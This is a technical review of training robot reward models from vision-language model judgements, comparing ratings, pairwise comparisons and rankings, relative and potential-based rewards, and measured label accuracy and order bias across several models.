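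Measured roughly in bits of information, a choice between two images carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among five ratings carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Ratings also share a scale, so 100 rated attempts spread evenly over the five levels put 4,000 pairs in order without another query. But if 90% of the attempts are rated "very bad" and the other four ratings share the rest equally, the average answer carries only 0.67 bits. A rating can therefore convey less than a comparison early in training, when the agent fails nearly every time.

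To fit a reward model to ratings, the program adds up the predicted rewards of an attempt and rescales the sums within each training batch so that they run from 0 to 1. Call the result R. Boundaries B₀ = 0 ≤ B₁ ≤ … ≤ Bₙ = 1 divide this range into one interval per rating, and the predicted probability of rating *i* is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The exponent is positive only if R lies between a rating's two boundaries, so the rating whose interval contains R is the most probable. With three ratings and boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, an attempt at R = 0.5 has a 35.8% chance of the middle rating and a 32.1% chance of each of the others. The program places the boundaries so that the predicted number of attempts with each rating matches the number in the batch.

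This fails when one rating dominates. If 1% of ratings are "good", a random batch of 64 contains no good attempt 53% of the time, so the program has no basis for placing that boundary. On Meta-World's drawer task, Luu and colleagues found that the reward model tended to predict the dominant rating for everything, even when Gemini's ratings were reasonable. Much the same happened to VLM Score on this task, which suggests that better training might have improved that baseline's results. Luu and colleagues add that comparisons are less affected, because a comparison always has a better and a worse side.

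Their remedy is to draw every batch from all the ratings, give rare ratings more weight, and replace the usual loss. For an attempt whose label is *y*, the new loss adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones:

$$\ell = |1-P(y)| + \sum_{i\neq y} P(i) = 2\,\bigl(1-P(y)\bigr)$$

The new loss can never exceed 2. The usual loss, −log P(*y*), has no upper limit. At P(*y*) = 0.01 it is 4.6, and its slope with respect to the probability is 50 times as steep as the new loss's. A wrong label that the model considers very unlikely therefore has much less influence under the new loss. Label smoothing, a common alternative that assumes a fixed rate of random errors, did not help, probably because nobody knows Gemini's error rate in advance.

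With these changes, Luu and colleagues report significantly better results than earlier rewards from vision-language models, in robot control and in tasks with higher-level actions. Because they both changed the question and improved the training on the answers, the gain doesn't establish that ratings are the better thing to ask for. But it is evidence against the view that a model's absolute judgements are too poor to train on.

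### Percentages for shuffled frames

A model can also score an image with other images for reference. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Value Learning, a method that prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a video of a robot. The model writes the percentages one after another, so it can keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

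The model receives the frames in random order, except for the first frame of the video, which the prompt identifies as the start. Without shuffling, the model returned percentages that rose steadily whatever the robot did. Ma and colleagues suspect that training on ordered video taught it to use the order as a clue. Shuffling forces it to use the content of each frame instead. The prompt has to mark the starting frame because many videos would look just as plausible backwards.

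The measure of quality was the rank correlation between the model's progress percentages and the true order of the frames. If four frames in order receive 0, 40, 30 and 80, the correlation is 0.8. A good method should score close to 1 on videos of experts, whose progress mostly rises. On RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, Generative Value Learning averaged 0.74. When the model was given one frame at a time, the average was −0.08, no better than guessing.

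This result is the clearest support for the premise that models need something to compare with. The answers that worked were scores, but they depended on the other frames, which blurs the line between scores and comparisons. The frames alone helped less on harder tasks. On 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears, the median correlation was 0.12. Adding one worked example of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37.

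Shuffling made the correlation separate failed attempts from expert videos well enough to detect success. Without it, failed attempts scored just as high. On simulated attempts, about half of them successful, calling a video successful when the correlation passed 0.5 was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded.

Ma and colleagues trained policies for seven real two-armed tasks from demonstrations, with and without extra weight on actions that raised the predicted percentage. The weights helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. Successes in ten trials fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears. Those two tasks also had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, because the camera above the table could not show the progress clearly. The measure also doesn't suit repetitive tasks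 such as stirring, where the frames have no single correct order.

A learning agent mostly produces attempts that don't look like an expert's. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) tested such attempts using 543 simulated kitchen videos from 27 tasks, made by inserting random movements into demonstrations. Generative Value Learning did reasonably well when the robot behaved almost like an expert, with correlations near or above 0.5 on most groups of tasks. On incomplete attempts, its progress percentages were far from the true values. The model's descriptions of the frames mentioned nearly every event that had happened, but between half and four fifths of the events they mentioned had not happened.

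Errors were most common when the robot strayed from the expert's path and the model was shown more than ten frames. Schroeder and colleagues' remedy, ROVER, splits the task into subtasks and shows the model three frames at a time: the first frame of the subtask, the previous frame and the current one. Its estimates followed true progress more closely. Even without subtasks, three frames in order did at least as well as 30 shuffled ones on short tasks. One or two well-chosen reference images may therefore be enough, which makes the method similar to a comparison.

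### Scores for whole episodes

The reward models in *RoboReward* score attempts without a reference video. Their scale runs from 1, for no change relevant to the task, to 5, for an attempt that meets every requirement. A 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 3 means the attempt made good progress but missed a major requirement or several smaller ones. These written definitions give the model a fixed standard, while VLM Score's prompt gave none for values between 0 and 1.

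In their test of 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. As a yardstick, if all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. These are some of the results:

| Model | Error, averaged over all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
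|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

GPT-5 mini's second place needs some caution because the team used that model to help create and check the labels, and the people who made the final check saw its reasoning. RoboArena is a fairer test because human evaluators had scored those 1,000 attempts. GPT-5 mini fell behind both RoboReward models and the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B there. The newest models in the table date from late 2025, but newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2 had a larger overall error than GPT-5. Results also varied a lot between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one collection of household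 tasks and 1.366 on one of tabletop tasks.

Whether such errors matter depends on how they affect training. In the Robomimic simulations, Lee and colleagues trained policies with several versions of their reward model, from the untrained one to the most accurate. Reward accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that accuracy could help people choose a reward model without training an agent for each candidate. But the versions all came from one base model and the experiment covered only three simulated tasks, so the correlation may not hold for models that make different kinds of mistakes.

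The real-robot trial had only two reward models, plus a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each run started from the same pretrained policy and lasted 6,000 steps. The table gives success over 20 trials:

| Reward during training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
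| Person | 75% | 90% |

The two models rank in the same order as in the benchmark. The person did best with only two possible rewards, which again suggests that correct answers matter more than finely graded ones. An episode lasted at most 70 steps, so a run needed scores for about 86 episodes or somewhat more. That is far fewer than the thousands of pairs in RL-VLM-F, although an agent that starts from random movements would need many more scored episodes.

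Lee and colleagues also examined three episodes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had misjudged. In one, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled. In another, the robot opened the drawer but received a 2, and the model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. In the third, the robot only held the monkey above the towel but received a 5 for placing it on the towel.

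The objects in these descriptions were right, but the decisive event was invented or missing. Comparison with a picture of the start might have shown that the drawer was still shut, since the two images would have looked the same. *RoboReward* does not test this, because every model in it gives scores.

### Ranking several images

If a model benefits from having other images in view, it could also rank more than two. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. For K images with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>K</sub>, numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

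$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

If three images have rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, the chance that the judge picks the first as best is 2.226/(2.226 + 1.221 + 0.670) = 54.1%. The chance that the second then beats the third is 1.221/(1.221 + 0.670) = 64.6%. The probability of the full ranking is therefore 0.541 × 0.646 = 34.9%, compared with 16.7% for a random order. The loss is −log 0.349 = 1.05. With two images, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

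A program can also split the ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss for each pair. Three images give three pairs, four give six and five give ten. Splitting treats the pairs as separate evidence, although they come from one answer. Earlier theoretical work reaches different conclusions about how much harm this does in practice.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested both approaches in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The tests used three Meta-World tasks with a transparent robot and a camera close to the object. Each run had 200 rounds of 500 steps. The first 18 rounds rewarded only exploration, and each of the other 182 ended with four queries about images drawn at random from the store. This rate is close to the one query per 100 steps used in the 2024 experiments, but each run lasted only 100,000 steps.

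Two pairwise methods served as baselines: RL-VLM-F with its two prompts, and a simpler version that asked directly for the better image. The oracle is a reference run that uses ground-truth information instead of the model's answers. The table shows final success rates and standard errors over five seeds, with 20 test episodes per seed. The last column is the unweighted average of the three tasks.

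| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74 ± 10.7% | 40 ± 16.4% | 22 ± 5.6% | 45% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86 ± 3.7% | 48 ± 19.3% | 41 ± 18.4% | 58% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81 ± 10.2% | 54 ± 13.2% | 26 ± 6.2% | 54% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 3 images | 83 ± 3.4% | 44 ± 18.7% | 36 ± 13.2% | 54% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 4 images | 84 ± 9.1% | 52 ± 16.0% | 45 ± 8.2% | 60% |
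| Ranking split into pairs, 5 images | 89 ± 7.1% | 47 ± 22.0% | 7 ± 4.4% | 48% |
| One pair, one prompt | 89 ± 5.1% | 39 ± 20.5% | 38 ± 15.9% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F (one pair, two prompts) | 92 ± 4.9% | 39 ± 16.2% | 28 ± 12.3% | 53% |
| Oracle | 86 ± 10.4% | 100 ± 0.0% | 88 ± 8.0% | 91% |

A different method came first on each task, and the standard errors are large. On Door Close, single runs of RL-VLM-F ended anywhere from 0% to 95%. Katkuri and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce with split rankings in nine tests, one for each task and list length. The largest difference, 26% against 7% on Button Press with five images, had a p-value of 0.045, which would be significant for a single test, but correcting for all nine raises it to 0.405. Five seeds are too few to prove that the methods are equally good, but these results give no reason to prefer one way of fitting a ranking.

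Longer rankings did not help consistently either. With four queries in each of 182 rounds, rankings and single-prompt pair comparisons both take 728 calls to the model. Ranking five images per call gives an order for 7,280 pairs instead of 728, yet average success was no higher. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle, and more images per call mean more near-identical pairs.

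RL-VLM-F made 1,456 calls because each pair takes two. Katkuri and colleagues point out that a Plackett-Luce run with a single three-image query per round needed only 182 calls, one eighth as many, and matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of five seeds. So far, though, its results are much less reliable. It averaged 49% on the drawer task, against 92% for RL-VLM-F, and one seed ended at 0%. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.116), probably because there were so few seeds.

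The choice of images made a larger difference than the form of the question. In a small additional test on the drawer task, again with one three-image query per round, picking images from different stages of progress instead of at random raised average success over three seeds from 27% to 93%. Venkataraman and colleagues compared only frames that were some time apart for a similar reason. If this holds up with more seeds and tasks, a user with a limited budget should make sure the images differ before worrying about how many to show at once.

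The gap to the oracle on Door Close and Button Press shows that the agent could have learned these tasks within 100,000 steps from better feedback. After several trials with different cameras, the team had picked tasks whose outcome is easy to see, because the models they tried had trouble with more complex scenes, especially grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in preliminary runs. None of the runs used scores, so they don't test whether the 2024 contrast between scores and comparisons holds for a current model.

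### One prompt or two

The two baselines based on pairs also bear on whether a model should describe the images before it chooses. In the 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, two prompts beat one on three of four tasks. In 2026, the two versions were almost level:

| Task (2026) | Two prompts | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 92% | 89% |
| Door Close | 39% | 39% |
| Button Press | 28% | 38% |

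The differences are well within the variation between seeds. GPT-5.6 Luna ran with its reasoning setting at "none", so extended reasoning before the answer did not take the place of the first prompt. A newer model may be able to compare two simple pictures without writing about them first. But the two studies share only the drawer task, and the two-prompt version lets the model answer that it sees no difference, while the one-prompt version forces a choice.

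Other evidence is also mixed. Luu and colleagues found that the quality of Gemini's ratings depended heavily on the analysis that preceded them. When Ma and colleagues had a model reason before judging whether a robot had succeeded, accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. A user who pays per call could use the second call to label another pair of images instead of prompting again about the same pair. With one prompt per pair, RL-VLM-F's 1,456 calls could have labelled twice as many pairs, but Katkuri and colleagues did not compare the two options.

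## What an ordering of still images cannot express

The reward model in RL-VLM-F puts all images on one scale from worst to best, but some tasks don't fit on such a scale. Suppose a robot has to patrol stations A, B and C clockwise, and its reward depends on the station it reaches. Moving from A to B is correct, so B needs a higher reward than A. For the same reason, C needs a higher reward than B, and A a higher reward than C, but no three numbers can meet all three conditions.

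More labels don't help. If the judge gives equally many labels of each kind, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three stations have the same reward. Every comparison then has a predicted probability of 50%, and the robot earns as much by standing still as by patrolling. Unequal rewards don't make patrolling the best choice either, because a full lap earns the average of all three rewards and shuttling between the two best stations earns at least as much.

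A reward function can also depend on more than the current state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, include rewards that depend on the action and on the states before and after it. For the patrol, the program can pay 1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each move the other way, so a lap earns 3. These payments can't be differences between station scores, because such differences always cancel over a lap:

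$$(r_B - r_A) + (r_C - r_B) + (r_A - r_C) = 0$$

### RingWorld and rewards for change

*VLM-AR3L* tested this case in July 2026 with RingWorld, a small environment where an agent must move clockwise around a closed loop. Agents failed the task with an absolute reward, which scores single images, but learned it with a relative reward, which is based on the change between two images. RingWorld isolates the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but stirring a pot and turning a crank have the same structure.

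The labels come from the same kind of question as in RL-VLM-F, but the program uses each label to train two networks. One scores single images, and the other takes two images and predicts which is better. In the second network, a shared encoder turns each image into 128 numbers, and a small comparison network turns the combined 256 numbers into a probability. The program averages the predictions of three copies of this network.

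While the agent trains, the program compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier, because neighbouring frames look too similar. It makes the comparison in both orders. Let p⁺ be the predicted probability that the current image is better when it comes first, and p⁻ the probability that the earlier image is better when that one comes first. The relative reward is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > \tau \text{ and } p^- < 1-\tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > \tau \text{ and } p^+ < 1-\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

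with a threshold τ of 0.52. For example:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | Both orders indicate progress |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | −1 | Both orders indicate a step back |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | The network prefers whichever image comes first |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | The preference is too weak |

Since τ is barely above one half, the check mostly removes contradictions and lets many weak preferences through. The agent receives a mixture of the two rewards:

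$$R = \alpha R_{\text{abs}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{rel}}$$

At the default α = 0.5, an absolute reward of 0.2 together with a relative reward of 1 gives 0.6.

Several tests in *VLM-AR3L* support the separate comparison network. Performance dropped without the two-way check, and also when the program subtracted one absolute score from another instead of using the network. The paper attributes the second drop to noise in the absolute scores, but the equation above shows that subtraction would fail on a loop even without noise. Using the vision-language model directly for every comparison also worked less well and took about 20 times as many queries.

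The relative reward was also more stable over time. When reward models from 512,000 and 942,000 training steps scored the same expert episode, their absolute rewards differed considerably, but the running total of their relative rewards changed less. This stability matters in long tasks because the agent keeps reaching unfamiliar states, and new labels can shift the scores of earlier states. Absolute rewards worked well when progress had a clear overall measure, and the mixture was best or close to best on most tasks.

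The comparison network still depends on its labels. An image of the robot at station B doesn't show which way it is moving, so the question must specify which image is earlier. If the robot covers more than half a lap in the 16 steps between images, its clockwise movement looks like a shorter counterclockwise one.

### Tasks that depend on more than one transition

Even rewards for transitions can't express some tasks. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must then keep moving that way. In a simpler case, there are two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and the agent must press a different colour in each room. If pressing red then green earns the maximum reward, and so does green then red, then both buttons are best choices in both rooms, so pressing red twice must also earn the maximum.

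The reward function could express this task if the state recorded which button the agent pressed first. A picture of the second room usually doesn't show that. Abel and colleagues note that a reward based on the full history would be more general, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning becomes difficult.

Other instructions concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A still image may not show whether the agent meets this requirement, because a robot that can still return from a room may look exactly like one that has just locked itself in. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), the source of this example instruction, proves that ordinary reward functions can express almost no tasks of this type. It reaches the same conclusion for tasks with several objectives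 and tasks that require a particular attitude to risk.

### Reward per step and the length of an episode

Drawer opening does have a clear order, but a correct order can still lead to the wrong behaviour. A comparison shows which of two states is better, but the reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward model's output as the reward for every step the agent spends in a state.

Suppose a gripper earns 0.9 per step just short of the goal, and finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. With ten steps left, hovering there earns 9 in total, so the agent does best by never finishing, even though the reward model ranked both states correctly. Popov and colleagues saw the same thing when their robot arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it.

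The labels can't prevent this, because adding a constant *c* to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged. To see what the constant does to behaviour, suppose the arm starts five steps away from the hovering position and earns 0.3 for each of those steps. It can also end the episode immediately by knocking the object off the table, which earns 0.1. These four rewards are in a sensible order: 0.1 for the accident, 0.3 on the way, 0.9 near the goal and 1 at the goal. The totals, without discounting, are:

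| Constant added to every reward | End by accident | Go and finish | Go and hover for ten steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10.5 | Hover |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 3.0 | Hover |
| −0.8 | −0.7 | −2.3 | −1.5 | Accident |
| −1 | −0.9 | −3.5 | −4.5 | Accident |

Finishing beats hovering only if *c* is below −0.89, and it beats the accident only if *c* is above −0.48. No constant makes finishing the best choice, so here the gaps between the rewards would have to change as well.

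*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that would produce the same data leads to an acceptable policy. Comparisons of single images fail this test when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

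Fixed-length episodes remove the problem with the constant, because *c* then adds the same amount to every policy's return. They also remove the incentive to hover in this example, as long as the agent keeps earning reward after it finishes. Ten steps at the goal then earn 10, while ten steps of hovering earn 9. This works reasonably well for a drawer that can stay open, but less well for tasks that end on completion.

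Comparing whole attempts of different lengths could also constrain the constant. In the table, hovering lasts 15 steps and finishing lasts six, so the constant affects their totals differently. Labeling the finished attempt as better would push the reward model towards a lower constant. Comparing clips of equal length wouldn't, because the constant cancels again.

### Potential-based shaping

Tan and colleagues' remedy for the hovering peg is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The technique starts with a reward *R* that already defines the task and adds the change in a potential Φ, a score for how promising a state is:

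$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the old state and *s′* the new one. Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the added rewards sum to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect this number, so the best policies under *R* are also the best under *R′*.

In the hovering example, let Φ be 0.9 near the goal, let γ be 1, and let the true reward be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Each hovering step adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, except the last, which adds 0 − 0.9 because Φ is 0 when the episode ends. Hovering therefore totals −0.9, while finishing at once totals 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The gap is 1, the same as under the true reward. Adding a constant to Φ before the end of the episode lowers both totals equally, and spacing the potentials differently doesn't change the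 gap.

Rewarding progress is not enough if the agent loses nothing when it moves back. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, quotes an experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away from it. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then gain 1 point in total, so circling for long enough earns more than the 100 points for arriving. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, the move back loses the bonus and the two moves lose 2 points in total.

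The same risk applies to the relative reward in *VLM-AR3L*. It gives −1 for moving back, but if the network detects an improvement but not its reversal, the agent can repeat the movement and keep the reward each time.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added transition reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the potential works as a hint. A learner that starts with the potential as its estimate of future reward makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Experience can then correct a poor initial estimate.

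This correction can still take a long time, and a good hint doesn't always save much of it. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary shaping. More usefully, it tolerated changes in the size of the reward terms much better, which made them easier to tune.

### Preference scores as a potential

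*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* combined this technique with RL-VLM-F in June 2026. Its method, VLM-PBRS, also learns a score *r*(*s*) from labelled image pairs, but uses it only to compute the potential:

$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode has ended} \\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the potential is 0.9 times that value. A score of −1 becomes a potential of 0.24, and a score of 2 becomes 0.79. At γ = 0.99, moving from the first state to the second adds a reward of 0.54. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the true goal reward of 1, so an agent that finishes the task and ends the episode still receives a positive reward at that step.

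The vision-language model can be small because label errors affect how quickly the agent learns, but not which policy is best. The team used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters that run on a single graphics card, and requested each label with one prompt. The best policy also stays the same when the potential changes during training, although the shifting rewards may slow learning.

In the comparison, RL-VLM-F's scores were added directly to the same true reward. This helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning to press a button, turn a burner knob and flip a light switch. Learning was faster with VLM-PBRS than with the true reward alone on all five tasks, though convergence in the kitchen was slower and less reliable. In a separate test, more accurate labels generally made learning faster.

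These experiments used fixed episodes of 500 or 280 steps, with a true reward of 1 for every step in which the object was at its goal. They are therefore better evidence about protection from misleading scores than about agents that delay the end of an episode. The method also needs that true reward, which RL-VLM-F was designed to do without. A simulator can check whether a microwave is open, but on a real robot somebody has to supply a success detector. If the detector ignores a vase the robot knocked over, potential-based shaping does not correct that mistake.

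### What one image hides

The orderings discussed so far depend on an image showing everything relevant about a state. In CartPole, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. One image shows only the position and the angle, so a pole passing through upright at high speed looks the same as a balanced one.

Still images don't show speed, but RL-VLM-F could still train CartPole agents because the policy received all four state variables, including the two velocities. A reward for keeping the pole upright is enough if the agent can learn which speeds keep it upright. The omission matters more when speed is part of the goal, as in "close the drawer slowly".

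Other information can be missing as well, and the additional inputs used in recent work recover different parts of it:

| Missing from one image | Clip of the agent | Path drawn on the last image | Demonstration video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, if the time between frames is known | Roughly, if colour marks time along the path | Shows the desired speed |
| Force | Only through visible effects | No | Only through visible effects |
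| Order of steps | Yes, if the clip covers them all | Only the order of places visited | Shows the desired order |
| Manner of movement | Yes | Mainly the route | Yes, including accidental habits |
| Hidden objects | Only if they come into view | No | Not in the agent's own scene |

A demonstration shows what the user wants but not what the agent did. RoboCLIP gets the second from a video of the agent's attempt, but it also rewards accidental habits such as the wrist twirl.

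In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tested drawing the gripper's path on the last image of each attempt. Their program records where the gripper went and uses the camera's known position and lens settings to project the route onto the image as a line, which changes from bright yellow at the start to a darker tone at the end. GPT-4o then compares two attempts using the two-stage prompts from RL-VLM-F. If two drawers end up equally far open, the lines can still show that one arm went straight to the handle and the other wandered first.

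On three Meta-World tasks, the lines raised label accuracy from 68% to 84% for pairs with nearly identical end states, and they also reduced errors for pairs that differed more. Singh and colleagues describe RL-VLM-F as judging attempts by their final images, but its code samples images from any point in an episode. Their baseline therefore differs somewhat from the original method, though a single image doesn't show the route in either case.

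Success also rose from below 50% to around 80%, but that gain combines the effect of the drawn paths with that of a term added to the reward model's loss, which favours high returns for the current policy. The label accuracy is clearer evidence for the paths. The experiments also included simulated walking and running tasks, where speed is the goal, but a scripted program with access to the true reward labelled those, so they don't show that a vision-language model can judge speed.

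A path drawn as a flat line also doesn't show depth, how hard the gripper squeezed, or what happened to an object outside the route. Singh and colleagues say that drawing paths is harder when something blocks the camera or the viewpoint is unusual. They suggest that several camera views might help, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' model being less accurate when it had only one camera.

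Clips contain more information than a drawn path, but this helps only if the model can use it. In the *ROVER* tests, errors were most common when the model was given many frames of an unusual attempt. *VLM-AR3L* uses single images on the grounds that judgements of multiple images or video are less reliable in complex scenes. One of its baselines, a version of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos, received 16 frames at a time and still produced poor rewards. That baseline left out part of the original training method, so its failure isn't strong evidence against video in general.

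Better labels also help only if the reward model can represent the difference they record. Suppose a judge sees video of one robot easing a drawer open and another wrenching it open, and prefers the gentle attempt. A reward model that receives one still image at a time has to give the same reward to any frame that appears in both attempts. Singh and colleagues' reward model receives the state and the action, so it can at least penalise large movements. Luu and colleagues' PLARE trains the policy directly on the recorded actions, which also preserves this information.

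All these methods have difficulty with force. A gripper holding a rigid mug looks the same whether it squeezes lightly or hard, and a longer video of the same grip wouldn't show the difference. A user who wants a gentle grip would need to give the reward model force sensor readings or limit the force in the robot's controller.

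## Wrong labels and how a policy exploits them

A reward model learns from labels that are sometimes wrong. To find out how often, Wang and colleagues compared the vision-language model's answers in RL-VLM-F with labels computed from each task's ground-truth reward. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress. As the difference grew, correct answers became more common, while wrong answers and answers of −1 became rarer. The trend was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer, but correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

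The ground truth in such a test can also be wrong. Meta-World's reward for Sweep Into includes a term for grasping the cube, which the arm doesn't need to do, so a label that contradicts this reward may still match what the user wants. A bigger concern is that the model mislabels pairs of similar images most often. Once an agent nearly succeeds on most attempts, its remaining improvements appear as small differences between such images.

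Label accuracy also depends on the model. On Fold Cloth, agents trained with GPT-4V's labels did much better than agents trained with Gemini-Pro's, possibly because cloth looks more complicated than a drawer or a ball. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' learning curves, so we don't know how much the accuracy of the labels differed. Even with GPT-4V's labels, the agent did worse on Fold Cloth than with labels computed from the ground-truth reward. This was the only one of the seven tasks where that happened.

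### Accuracy by model

*VLM-AR3L* measured label accuracy for ten models in 2026, with 100 image pairs per task. In 50 pairs the second image showed more progress, and in the other 50 it did not. These are the results for seven of the models on five of the ten tasks (Milk Cow is a Minecraft task):

| Model | CartPole | Pass Water | Sweep Into | Drawer Open | Milk Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 91% | 70% | 87% | 84% | 78% |
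| GPT-4.1-nano | 66% | 65% | 81% | 65% | 62% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 53% | 73% | 79% | 56% | 61% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56% | 62% | 69% | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50% | 70% | 52% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 67% | 48% | 47% | 7% | 62% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored between 70% and 91% across all ten tasks. Several small open models scored near 50% on most robot tasks, and a score of exactly 50% probably means the model gave the same answer every time. Gemma-3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, which is unlikely to result from random guessing, since a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses only 8% of the time. The scoring also counted "unsure" as "the second image is not better", so a model that always answered "unsure" would score 50% too.

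CLIP failed differently on the drawer task, where its accuracy was 7%. It gave only seven correct answers in total, so it must have been wrong on at least 43 of the 50 pairs in each half. Neither a constant answer nor random guessing would produce that result. CLIP's similarity to "The drawer is opened" reliably fell as the drawer opened. Reversing its answers would have given 93% accuracy, but nobody would know to reverse them without ground-truth labels. An agent trained to maximise this similarity would get more reward for keeping the drawer shut than for opening it.

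Label accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. Across three prompts, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 61% to 87% on Soccer and from 58% to 70% on Pass Water. The table above gives the highest figure for Pass Water, but the training runs used the shortest prompt, which scored 58% on that task and 73% on Soccer. The agents still solved both tasks at their best checkpoints, so a modest majority of correct labels can be enough on simple tasks. With Phi-3.5 or MiniCPM as the judge, the agents' performance broadly followed label accuracy.

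### Swapping the two images

A model's preference between two images should not depend on which comes first. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested this with 100 images per task from expert attempts. The test covered every pair in both orders, plus each image paired with itself, for a total of 10,000 questions per task. A model without order bias would choose the second image about half the time.

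| Task | Model | Chose the second image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | Ovis2 16B | 81% | 59.4% |
| Window open | Ovis2 16B | 94% | 54.7% |
| Door open | Ovis2 16B | 89% | 48.5% |
| Drawer open | Ovis2 16B | 93% | 47.7% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL 8B | 40% | 75.3% |
| Top burner | Qwen3-VL 8B | 41% | 70.2% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL 8B | 56% | 60.4% |

Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%. The two models can't be compared directly, because they labelled different tasks with different prompts. When the target object was in the same state in both images, the ground-truth choice was the image with the gripper closer to the object. This rule was in the prompt for the kitchen tasks but not in the one for the Meta-World tasks.

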